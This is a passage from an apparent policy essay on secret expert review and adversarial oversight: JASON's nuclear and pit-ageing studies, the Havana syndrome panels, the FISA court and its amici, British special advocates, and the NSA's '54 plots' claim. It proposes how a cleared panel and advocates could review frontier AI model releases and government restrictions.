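The public got the summary quickly, largely by accident. It was unclassified, but Garwin writes that the Energy Department still "owned" it and had not cleared it. On August 4 a senator who had a copy read a passage aloud to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. Garwin, a co-author, says the passage was out of context. The department then gave the whole text to Senator Exon, and it became public that day.

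One week later Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear test explosions, however small. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Clinton credits assurances from the Energy Secretary and the laboratory directors and does not mention JASON, but Drell had just briefed the laboratories' leaders. The Defense Department had wanted the treaty to permit tests of up to 500 tons if a serious fault appeared. Clinton decided instead that the country could withdraw from the treaty in that case, the same remedy as in JASON's seventh conclusion. JASON seems likely to have had some influence, though others could easily have proposed a standard withdrawal clause.

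The published text also let people check what politicians claimed about it. In September a senator called the study political and its conclusions "generally preordained" (Congressional Record, 1995). He quoted the authors' support for experiments that don't reach criticality as proof that they backed the kind of work his opponents had tried to stop. He was right about those experiments, but anyone with the summary could see, a few lines later, that the authors rejected hydronuclear tests.

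He also complained that some members of the study group supported hydronuclear experiments, and that the group had reached consensus by being unclear. This complaint was harder to check because the summary contains no dissent. A reader couldn't tell whether everyone had agreed or some had given in.

### How long plutonium lasts

The core of a nuclear weapon is a shell of plutonium called a pit, which radioactive decay slowly damages. If pits wear out after a few decades, the United States needs a factory to replace them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons, would build the factory. Its own laboratories were also assessing how long pits last, so critics had reason to want a second opinion.

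Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group with no access to the secrets, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review by people with clearances. He did so by amending a defence bill, and JASON was assigned the review.

The public version, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues' *Pit Lifetime* (2007), names 13 authors and lists the six questions the NNSA had set them. It also gives the laboratories' method. Each weapon has a margin *M* and an uncertainty *U*, and officials can certify it only while *M* is greater than *U*. If ageing reduces the margin by a known amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays constant, the pit's lifetime is:

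T = (M₀ − U₀) ÷ S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. With invented numbers, a margin of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and a loss of 0.05 a year give 120 years. A weapon with a margin of only 5 would last 20 years. Now suppose the laboratories have slightly underestimated the uncertainty, which is really 4.5. The first weapon's lifetime falls to 110 years, but the second's falls to 10. Hemley and colleagues warned about this problem, noting that for weapons with low margins, different ways of handling errors give different answers.

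They concluded that most types of pit would last more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways of dealing with the rest. The real values of *M*, *U* and *S* stayed secret, but a physicist without a clearance could still examine the reasoning and see where it was weakest. That is about as much as a public summary can offer when the data would help an enemy.

The NNSA announced the result itself, adding that warheads also suffer from corrosion and ageing explosives. At the time the government wanted to develop a new warhead, partly because of doubts about the old ones. In *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the Federation of American Scientists said the finding should transform that debate but probably wouldn't, because the real aim was to keep a production line going. Congress refused to fund the warhead about a year later. It had several reasons, but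 JASON had removed one of the main arguments for the programme. Senator Warren's office cited the study in a recent letter criticising the NNSA's plans for new pits.

The NNSA asked JASON six questions about whether the laboratories' science was sound. It did not ask whether the country needed new warheads, so the study influenced that decision through the conclusions that people outside JASON drew from it.

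### Two breaks with sponsors

Reviewers show their independence most clearly when keeping it means losing something. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit three people DARPA had chosen. The members refused, and DARPA ended the relationship. This was a serious loss because other agencies' money also reached JASON through DARPA. After much negotiation, an office higher in the Pentagon took over the funding, and the members kept their right to choose colleagues.

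The second break, in 2019, is harder to interpret. The Pentagon declined to renew the contract, and this became public when a congressman asked about it at a hearing. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported the hearing the next day. The Pentagon said the change made economic sense. That may be true, and there is no proof that the group's advice had annoyed anyone. But advisers have a reason to avoid annoying a client that can drop them with a few weeks' notice.

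Members of both parties protested that the country would lose "sober and sound advice", in the words of a letter quoted by FAS (2019). The NNSA stepped in with a contract of about eight months for three studies, which Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23* lists as cyber security, high-altitude nuclear detection and pit ageing. In December Congress ordered the Pentagon to resume its arrangement with JASON, according to FAS (2019). The Pentagon then requested no money for it in the following year's budget, so the House added $3 million (FAS).

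JASON survived both times because it had more than one client and had supporters in Congress, but its future is still not secure. In 2021 the Pentagon awarded MITRE a contract worth up to $47 million to run the group, according to HigherGov. The notice of May 2026 gave the contract's expiry date as August 27, 2026 and invited research centres to express interest in taking over. In March, the Pentagon's research office had already placed a one-year order for JASON's support, worth up to $7 million and running to the end of February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026).

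### When the sponsor dislikes the answer

The 2019 rescue left JASON dependent on the NNSA while it was reviewing the agency's case for new pits. In a short letter, JASON (2019), the group urged the government to re-establish pit production "expeditiously". Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained, in FAS's *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, that the letter "provides no data at all on anything". Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland noticed that it called for research to determine when ageing might become a problem, which implied that nobody yet knew.

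The timing looks bad because the agency had saved the group and then received advice that suited it. That doesn't show that the advice was wrong or that gratitude influenced it. If the letter had been like *Pit Lifetime*, outsiders could have judged its argument, but it gave them little to examine except the relationship between the two organisations.

Congress later ordered a fuller study, which JASON finished in March 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the unclassified summary. In July the NNSA sent a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that showed the title and date but left both pages of text blank. The agency cited Exemption 5, the protection for internal deliberation that officials later claimed for the AI testing framework. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked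 whether the agency was suppressing science that conflicted with its programme.

On August 7 the NNSA released the two-page summary it had blanked out, but continued to withhold the full report. JASON found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". Nothing in the summary looks dangerous to publish, and blanking it out made a mild document look scandalous.

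| Study | What the public could read | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A shortened report with named authors, the sponsor's questions and the method | Most pits last more than 100 years |
| 2019 | A letter of about two pages, without data | Resume pit production "expeditiously" |
| 2026 | Two pages, with no authors named | Plutonium is ageing slowly |

Both sides said the new summary supported them. Spaulding said in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that ageing posed no risk to the existing stockpile. According to the standfirst of Spaulding and Asplund's *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, elite scientists say the problem "doesn't exist". That overstates the summary, in which JASON vouched only for present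 performance, reported that some ageing effects had appeared since 2010, and recommended establishing production capabilities that "may be needed" later. The agency disputes the critics' reading in Fretwell's *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026).

The critics have a good argument about urgency. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports a working estimate of $25 billion for one of the two planned factories, and slow ageing is a reason to take more time before spending it. But JASON no longer gave the public a pit lifetime in years, so outsiders can't work out how much time there is. The group also warned that some statistical analyses were "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and needed outside review, but readers can't tell whose analyses it meant.

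### When cleared panels disagree

Starting in 2016, American diplomats and spies in Cuba, and later elsewhere, reported strange sounds, dizziness, headaches and trouble thinking. These complaints became known as Havana syndrome. Many people suspected an attack with a secret weapon, and the State Department asked JASON to investigate.

In a 2018 report, JASON concluded that the sounds on most of the recordings it examined came from crickets, not microwaves. The public saw the report only in 2021, after journalists obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. In another study that year, JASON again found no compelling evidence of an attack with radio waves or any other directed energy.

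Other experts leaned towards a different conclusion. In December 2020 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that directed, pulsed radio energy was the most plausible explanation for some of the early cases. In February 2022 a panel of cleared experts working for the intelligence agencies found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain the main features of some cases. A year later most of the agencies thought it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible. In January 2025 two of them, but not the others, moved somewhat towards the possibility of a foreign weapon.

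The findings conflict less than they seem to, though someone reading only the headlines would conclude that cleared scientists can be found to support anything. The 2022 panel mainly asked what could cause such symptoms, while JASON looked for evidence that a weapon had actually done so. Radio energy could be a plausible cause even though nobody had good evidence of an attack. The panels did disagree about how much weight to give the medical reports and how practical such a weapon would be, and the public had too little of the evidence to settle those points.

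Outsiders could check one part of JASON's findings because the Associated Press had published a recording from Cuba. In January 2019, two biologists without security clearances identified the sound on it as the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket. They reached the same conclusion about the noise as JASON, whose report was still secret. The published recording did more to support JASON's credibility on this point than its members' eminence could have, but it didn't show why the diplomats felt ill.

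Disagreement between secret panels can still be useful, because it shows that the answer depends partly on who reviewed the evidence. To use it, the public needs to know what question each panel was asked, what kind of evidence each saw, and which of the earlier panel's claims the later one rejects. The later panel should have to publish this, even if the evidence stays classified.

### The pathogen panel

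JASON disclosed more in its summaries than an American committee did about its reviews of experiments on dangerous viruses. In December 2017 the government ended a three-year pause in funding for research that might make influenza and some other viruses more dangerous. From then on, the committee, which was part of the Department of Health and Human Services, reviewed proposals for such research before the department funded them.

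In 2018 the committee approved influenza work by two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands. Both were already famous for altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The department did not announce the approvals, and the public learned of them in February 2019 from the magazine Science. The department did not publish the committee's membership or its reasons for approving the work.

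The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in The Washington Post that people all over the world would bear the risk of an accident but could not see why the committee thought the benefits were worth it. The department replied that the reviews contained proprietary information and details relevant to competition for grants.

That is a fair reason to black out an unpublished laboratory method, but it can't explain why the department withheld the committee's names or its general reasons for thinking the work safe enough. A better defence of anonymity would be that reviewers of such research may receive threats, and the garage burned during the Vietnam War shows that this can happen. But the department could still have published the members' fields and employers, so that people could see whether friends of the applicants dominated the committee.

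The pathogen committee also needed openness more than JASON did, because its bad recommendations could lead directly to an experiment, while JASON's sponsor can ignore a bad report.

Reviewers of the system later agreed with much of the criticism. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department share information about the reviewers' expertise and how they apply their criteria. That year the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a separate panel whose members' names are public, called for the system to cover more research and be more open. The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to create a public source of information about such dangerous research. A public list of projects would prevent another unannounced approval, but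 people also need to know why projects are approved.

### What an AI version would need

JASON studied AI for the Pentagon and reported in January 2017 that it saw no sign that rapid progress in machine learning was bringing a similar revolution in general-purpose intelligence. It treated fears of catastrophe as mostly uninformed. That judgment has held up poorly, which shows that eminent scientists from neighbouring fields can misjudge a fast-changing technology. An AI panel would therefore need people who currently work with frontier models.

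Most of those people have a stake in the companies, but a panel that barred all of them would have outdated knowledge. Drell's solution in 1995 seems better. He included four veterans of the weapons laboratories among the 14 authors and published all the names. The laboratories had traditionally favoured testing, so the veterans' signatures on a report that found little need for it made the report more credible than another professor's would have. An AI panel could do the same with a few former company researchers, as long as members without financial ties made up the majority and ran the panel.

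Letting members choose their successors would protect the panel from a government that wanted to pack it, as it protected JASON in 2002. But people tend to elect others like themselves, which may be why physicists dominated JASON for so long. A national academy could fill a third of the seats, with no role for the sponsor or the companies.

The panel would also need the power to choose some of its own questions. Otherwise, a sponsor might ask only whether a company's tests were competent, and the panel would never report on whether the company ran the right tests. The four scientists who studied the possible use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam asked a question that the Pentagon hadn't, and it was probably the most important one JASON took up during the war. Members could reserve, say, a quarter of their time for studies they choose and publish the list of questions each year, including any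 for which officials had refused to provide evidence.

Access would be harder to arrange for an AI panel than it was for JASON. The government owns the nuclear weapons laboratories and can order them to brief a panel. Private companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so a government sponsor couldn't supply it. Unless a law let the panel demand documents, it would depend on the companies' goodwill, as evaluators like METR do now.

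The blank pages of July 2026 are the best argument for a legal duty to publish. Marking a summary "unclassified" was not enough, because the sponsor still controlled it. The panel itself should write the public summary and release it by a fixed date. Officials could remove passages for stated reasons, but never the whole text, and the panel would add a redaction statement. The panel's budget should run for several years, so that a sponsor can't cancel the contract over an unwelcome summary.

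Members who disagree need a way to put their dissent on record. The senator's claim that JASON hid a disagreement in 1995 would have been easy to check if the summary had recorded each author's position on the disputed tests. An AI panel could publish short signed dissents and send any that contain secrets to a committee of legislators with clearances. Some members would use this to grandstand, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving readers unable to tell how far the members agreed.

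None of these rules would make the panel answerable to the public. JASON advises officials, and voters can't appoint or remove its members. The protesters of 1972 objected to this, and better summaries would not have satisfied them. An AI panel should therefore only advise, and leave the decision to release or restrict a model to an official whom legislators can question and dismiss. If that official rejects the panel's advice, the law should require a public explanation.

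## The US surveillance court and advocates with security clearances

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court read secret evidence, as JASON's members do, but their decisions are binding, while officials can ignore JASON's advice. The court, which Congress created in 1978, rules on requests to wiretap or search people for foreign intelligence. The government generally has to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The judges usually hear only from the government, and the target doesn't know about the request and so can't object.

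In July 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), described its procedure to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Edward Snowden had just revealed that the court was approving the collection of Americans' phone records in bulk. Eleven federal district judges took turns on duty in Washington, a week at a time, and most applications went through five steps:

1. Justice Department lawyers submit a proposed application at least seven days before they want a ruling.
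2. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge.
3. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff pass on. The judge may want more facts, a shorter authorisation or a hearing.
4. The government files a final application, with or without changes, or gives up.
5. The judge rules.

If there is a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer attends with a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance.

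### What a 99% approval rate measures

From 1979 to 2012 the court refused 11 of about 34,000 applications, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Walton answered that the approval rate of over 99% counted only final applications, and that the government often changed or dropped a proposal after learning that the judge would not approve it. In October 2013 he reported that 24.4% of matters between July and September had involved substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers it received, as a result of the court's questions or actions. He admitted that it could be "a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

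Texas Public Radio (2013) noted that his letters also left the court open to the charge of working too closely with the government's lawyers, since the court's staff might meet with them two or three times a week. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a staff lawyer might use the same meeting to stop a bad application or to help the government word it better.

The official statistics now include both ways of counting. The Department of Justice (2026) gave these figures for 2025:

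| What is counted | Total | Approved unchanged | Modified or partly refused | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications that included electronic surveillance | 250 | 242 | 8 | 0 |
| Proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches | 257 | 157 | 97 | 3 |

In 2025 the court approved either 97% or 61% of applications unchanged, depending on how they are counted. The second figure is more informative, but it doesn't show whether the judges are strict. In 2024 they changed or partly refused about 26% of comparable proposals, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. In 2025 the figure was 39%, including the three refusals. The judges may have become more demanding or the applications worse.

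Suppose officials are considering 1,000 applications, 150 of them weak. If they expect a strict judge, they might drop 145 of the weak ones and file 855. The judge refuses the remaining five weak ones and approves 99.4% of those filed. If they expect a lenient judge, they file all 1,000, the judge refuses the five worst, and the approval rate is 99.5%.

Modification rates have a similar problem. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a set of tables from the privacy group EPIC, shows that the court modified 141 of 178 requests for business records in 2013 but only 4 of 170 in 2014. If judges add the same reporting clause to every order, the rate will stay high until the government starts putting the clause in its drafts, and will then fall even if the judges review requests as closely as before. The judges probably didn't lose interest within a year.

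Walton also pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. The comparison is fair but limited, because someone prosecuted with evidence from a criminal wiretap can usually see the application later and challenge it. Defendants in foreign-intelligence cases almost never see theirs, so an error the judge misses will probably stay hidden.

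### The Carter Page applications

Comparing an approved application with the files behind it is more useful. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, did this in a December 2019 report on the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the court had approved four applications to wiretap Page.

Horowitz found 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI treated Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion. It didn't tell the court that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about some of the same Russians. When an FBI supervisor asked about this before the final renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

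The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted parts of the reports, but agents left the contradictions out of the next two renewals. The Justice Department later conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least those two renewals. Horowitz found no evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he was not satisfied with the explanations for the errors.

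The judges could hardly have discovered any of this, since everything they read came from people who wanted the wiretap.

Horowitz then looked at whether the FBI had been careless in other applications. Agents are supposed to keep a file with a supporting document for each factual claim in an application. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications. The FBI could not find the files for four of them, and his auditors found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all of the other 25, with an average of about 20 per application.

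This sounds worse than it probably was, because a claim can be true even if the supporting document is missing. The Justice Department eventually reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court and considered four of them material. But the auditors only checked the claims the FBI had made and didn't look for facts it had left out. Omissions were the main problem in Page's case, and the audit provides little evidence of how common they are.

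### The friends of the court

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 gave the court a way to hear from someone other than the government. The court's presiding judges choose a pool of outsiders, mostly lawyers, who can get security clearances. A judge may appoint one as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") to argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology. The judge must do so if an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. An amicus can read the application and any other material the judge considers relevant.

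The court doesn't call on them often. In 2024 it received 352 applications, while it and its appeal court made seven appointments. Even if each appointment was for a different case, the advocates took part in only about one case for every 50 applications. The courts' administrators published the names of the five people appointed. The public can also learn how many times a judge found an appointment inappropriate (never, in 2024), but the statute, as summarised by PolicyRisk, bars the administrators from posting the findings themselves.

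An advocate would probably not have prevented the surveillance of Carter Page. The FBI's applications to monitor him depended on facts, not on a new reading of the law, so the judges had no duty to appoint an advocate. An advocate who read the same misleading file would have been misled too. Judge John Bates, who had presided over the court before Walton, warned Congress in January 2014 that advocates could not help much with the facts because they could neither talk to the target nor investigate independently. But an experienced defence lawyer might have asked whether Page had ever worked with another agency, and the FBI would have had to answer. That question did come up inside the FBI, and someone there answered it with a forged email.

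Advocates have been more useful on legal questions. In January 2025 the court considered an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique, and appointed an advocate (an amicus). It refused the request because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the "facilities or places" it wanted to monitor. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not describe the advocate's argument in its statement accompanying the redacted opinion (ODNI, 2025), so readers cannot tell from the statement whether the government would have won without an advocate in the case.

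A drug-trafficking case is better evidence. It arose under Section 702, a law that let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed the general procedures once a year. In late 2024 the government asked to use Section 702 against the drug trade, including targets with no connection to a foreign power. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans. In February 2025 the judge ruled that parts of the procedures for searching and handling the data violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches.

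The two advocates, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, had warned that the plan would expose more information about Americans to National Security Agency staff who vet foreign travellers. In response, the government further limited how that information could be shared, according to an April 2026 report by PCLOB, the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. PCLOB also wrote of the advocates that the court and the government had been "frequently crediting their arguments". This general praise deserves some caution because PCLOB is part of the executive branch and President Trump had removed its three Democratic members in January 2025.

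### More advocates, then no law to review

Congress had made these appearances routine in April 2024 by requiring the court to appoint an advocate for every Section 702 review, unless the court found that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court also had to rule within 60 days of the government's submission, except in extraordinary circumstances.

The 2025 annual review left the advocates little time. The government filed on January 17, and the judge appointed Jeffress and Mayo on January 21. Their brief was due three weeks later, while they were also working on the drug case. The judge approved the procedures on March 18, the sixtieth day after the filing. The judge also chose the questions the advocates had to answer. This practice keeps the argument relevant, but it may leave advocates no chance to raise a problem the judge hasn't noticed.

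The 2024 law also let congressional leaders and the heads of certain committees attend the court's proceedings, or send staff. The Justice Department, which represents the government before the court, wrote the rules for these observers. According to PCLOB, the rules stop them from taking notes, limit what they may tell colleagues, and exclude them from parts of the proceedings. Members of Congress don't have to accept the rules, but their staff do.

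Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Orders already in force continue until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden and others, who have long sought a warrant requirement, wanted major reforms first.

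The debate was partly about a ruling that the public couldn't read. A senator told colleagues that on March 17 the court had found "major compliance problems" (Congressional Record, 2026), and the press had reported that the administration was appealing. EPIC sued in the autumn to obtain the opinion.

Now that Section 702 has expired, there will be no new reviews in which the advocates are guaranteed a role unless Congress restores the law. Once the existing orders end, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. An individual order protects the target better than an annual review of procedures, but an advocate has to take part only when the case raises a new legal question.

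### Britain's special advocates

In Britain, a lawyer with security clearance acts in the interests of a particular person, who knows about the case but can't see all the evidence. Parliament introduced these special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man facing deportation as a security threat had not had a proper hearing. In 2013 it extended the system to ordinary civil claims involving national security.

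The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints each advocate from a list of vetted barristers. The advocate can talk freely with the person and the person's own lawyers until reading the secret material. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object. The advocate argues that the government should disclose more, then cross-examines its witnesses in a closed hearing.

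In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people under control orders (restrictions such as curfews for terrorism suspects) must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively. The government could keep its sources secret but had to disclose the essence of its case, in a summary lawyers call a gist. A man who hears only that secret intelligence shows he is dangerous can't tell his advocate much, but if he hears that he allegedly met a bomb-maker in Leeds in March, he may be able to prove that he was in hospital. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to the case of an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination.

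Many of the advocates think the system is unfair. When the government proposed to expand it in 2011, they objected that they could not ask their clients about the most important evidence, that the government often disclosed material late, and that in practice they could not call expert witnesses. They could ask for permission to speak to their clients, but rarely did, because the request would reveal their thinking to the other side.

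The government replied that closed hearings were better than settling claims it could not defend without revealing secrets. It had settled with former Guantánamo detainees in 2010 for that reason, so no court ever tested their allegations. It also suggested that a team walled off from the officials fighting the case could check advocates' messages to their clients. The argument about settlements is sound if settlement is the only alternative, but it doesn't address the complaint about talking to clients. Having a separate team check the messages would resolve much of that complaint.

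Unlike the American advocates, special advocates have caught the government in a factual error. In 2006 one of them worked on two separate deportation cases and noticed that the government had given incompatible accounts of who had used a particular false passport. Neither client could have found this, since each knew only his own case. The discovery also depended on luck, because a different advocate in the second case would have seen nothing wrong. The British judge Lord Kerr wrote in 2011 that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead", and the Carter Page applications are a good example.

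### Two advocates for AI

A confidential review of a frontier model could be one-sided in two ways. When a developer wants approval, the reviewer hears mainly from the developer, and nobody speaks for the people the model might harm. A security-cleared advocate for the public could oppose release. When the government wants to restrict a model based on classified evidence, the developer can't respond to evidence it hasn't seen, but a cleared advocate could oppose the restriction on its behalf.

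An advocate with a security clearance would need someone to persuade other than the officials who had already made the decision. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models by letter, without a judge's involvement. Congress would have to create a small panel, perhaps of federal judges with technical staff, to decide contested releases and review restrictions within days.

Appointing advocates as Britain does would be a mistake here, because the government would be choosing its own opponent in every restriction case. The panel should draw both advocates from a standing pool that Congress funds for several years at a time. The developer could object to an advocate who had worked for a competitor, but should have no general veto. Lawyers alone would miss technical faults, so each advocate should work with an engineer. Most suitable engineers will have worked for an AI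 company, so the pool should publish their past employers.

The panel should also appoint an advocate for the public in every case. The surveillance court appoints advocates for cases that raise new legal questions, so none reviewed the applications to surveil Page. The court handles hundreds of applications a year, but developers probably release few enough frontier models for an advocate to attend every review.

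The public's advocate needs to see more than the developer's submission, or she will be in the same position as the judges who relied on the FBI's account of Page. She should be able to read internal drafts, question employees without a manager present, and order a few days of further tests. METR noticed the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed-up only because it had both. The developer should also have to swear that it has disclosed the evidence against its safety case, and face penalties if it leaves any out.

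The developer's advocate has the British problem in a worse form. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group has found a way around a model's safeguards. The developer's engineers might know that they fixed the flaw last week, but the advocate wouldn't know this and couldn't ask them. The government should have to give the developer a gist that names the dangerous capability and the type of safeguard that failed, but not how the agency found out. A walled-off team could approve any further questions the advocate wants to ask the developer. If the developer has staff with security clearances, officials could often show them the evidence, and the advocate would be needed only for evidence from the most sensitive sources.

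In an emergency, the government could restrict the model first and provide the gist within, say, 48 hours. If it refused to provide the gist, the restriction would lapse after two weeks. Officials would sometimes have to choose between risking a source and letting a model return. That is a real drawback, but without the deadline a single unexplained letter could keep a product off the market indefinitely.

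The government can appeal when the surveillance court refuses an application. When the court approves one, the target doesn't know and so can't appeal, and an advocate appointed as amicus has no right to. Over many years this could tilt the law toward the government, since the higher court mostly hears complaints that the judges were too strict. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for an amendment that would have let advocates ask for a higher court's opinion, among other new powers, but the underlying bill never became law.

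For AI, both advocates should be able to appeal within a short deadline. A developer might reasonably fear that the public's advocate would appeal every release to cause delay. The panel could let a model go on sale during the appeal if the developer can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. If the developer plans to publish the model's underlying files, release should wait until the appeal is decided, because nobody can recall copies.

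At a minimum, the public should learn the advocate's name, the questions the panel considered, and which of the advocate's objections it accepted. The surveillance court's yearly statistics include only the name, though its released opinions sometimes include the rest.

An advocate whose job is to oppose every release will object each time, however safe the model, so outsiders learn nothing from the objection alone. They could learn more from an appeal if she is free not to bring one. If she drops her opposition after seeing everything, that is some evidence that the model is acceptable, and if she appeals, people know that an informed insider still thinks the decision was wrong. She could be captured too, because a developer would have every reason to be friendly to her. A fixed term and a ban on working for AI companies for a few years afterwards would make that harder, though the ban would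 put off some of the best candidates.

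## The NSA phone records programme and successes nobody could see

The surveillance court repeatedly approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. When Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public in June 2013, officials defended it partly by saying it had prevented attacks.

Any agency that prevents harm ends up making this kind of argument. A successful attack leaves victims and leads to an official inquiry, but one that fails early may be recorded only in a classified file. Such an agency therefore struggles to earn output legitimacy, which rests on good results, and can easily lose it.

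Voters don't seem to reward prevention much even when it is public. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with data on disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, although the paper estimated that $1 of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Votes for a president's party are only a rough guide to trust in an agency. But if voters give little credit for public preparedness spending, an agency that works in secret can probably expect even less.

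Even a careful citizen who isn't short-sighted would gain little trust in an overseer from years without a disaster. Suppose an AI disaster has a 2% chance in any year, and good oversight halves the risk. She starts out thinking the overseer is equally likely to be good or useless. Ten years without a disaster should raise her belief that the overseer is good only from 50% to 53%, because a decade without one was likely either way (90% with a good overseer, 82% with a useless one). A disaster in the eleventh year would then cut it to 36%. People who judge mostly by outcomes, as participants did in the experiments on secret operations, would probably react more sharply.

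### Fifty-four events

On June 18, 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that two surveillance programmes had helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". One was the phone records programme, and the other collected the communications of foreigners abroad under Section 702. At the same hearing an FBI official described a plot to bomb the New York Stock Exchange, which MPR News put in its headline, *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled* (2013). A week later Alexander put the number of events at 54.

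Alexander's wording was mostly careful. He said the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" and, in many cases, had helped to disrupt plots. ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how politicians dropped these qualifications. Mike Rogers, who chaired the committee, told the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times. The NSA shares the blame, since a slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". A congressman cited 54 foiled plots when he opposed an amendment to end the collection of phone records. The House narrowly rejected the amendment.

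The number shrank whenever somebody asked what it counted.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases to which either programme had contributed | 54 |
| Cases that Alexander called plots (the rest were material support for terrorism) | 42 |
| Cases with some link to the United States | 13 |
| Cases in which officials said phone records had helped | 12 |
| Plots that Alexander credited to phone records in October 2013 | 1, perhaps 2 |

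The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander made the last concession to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, had read the classified list of cases and told Alexander that "these weren't all plots and they weren't all thwarted". The NSA had promised the House Intelligence Committee a breakdown, but Rogers and another member of that committee repeated the inflated version. Access to the classified list led to a public correction only when someone who had read the list was willing to contradict the NSA.

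The NSA publicly identified four of the 54 cases, and reporters found weaknesses in three of them. Nobody was charged with planning to attack the stock exchange. A British tip, rather than NSA surveillance, led the authorities to David Headley, who was involved in a plot against a Danish newspaper. The NSA intercepted an email that exposed Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway, but the FBI could already monitor such email accounts under older powers.

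The NSA said its surveillance had played the dominant role in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man convicted of sending $8,500 to the Somali militant group Al Shabab. Senator Ron Wyden argued that even in this case the NSA could have obtained a court order for the phone records it needed. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had read the classified record ruled that the phone records programme had been illegal. It added that if officials' public statements had made the programme seem important to Moalin's case, that impression was inconsistent with the record.

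An outsider in late 2013 could reasonably have assumed that officials had released their best examples, and so dismissed the other 50 cases too. That judgement would have been about right for the phone records, but would have badly underestimated Section 702.

### Two verdicts from one board

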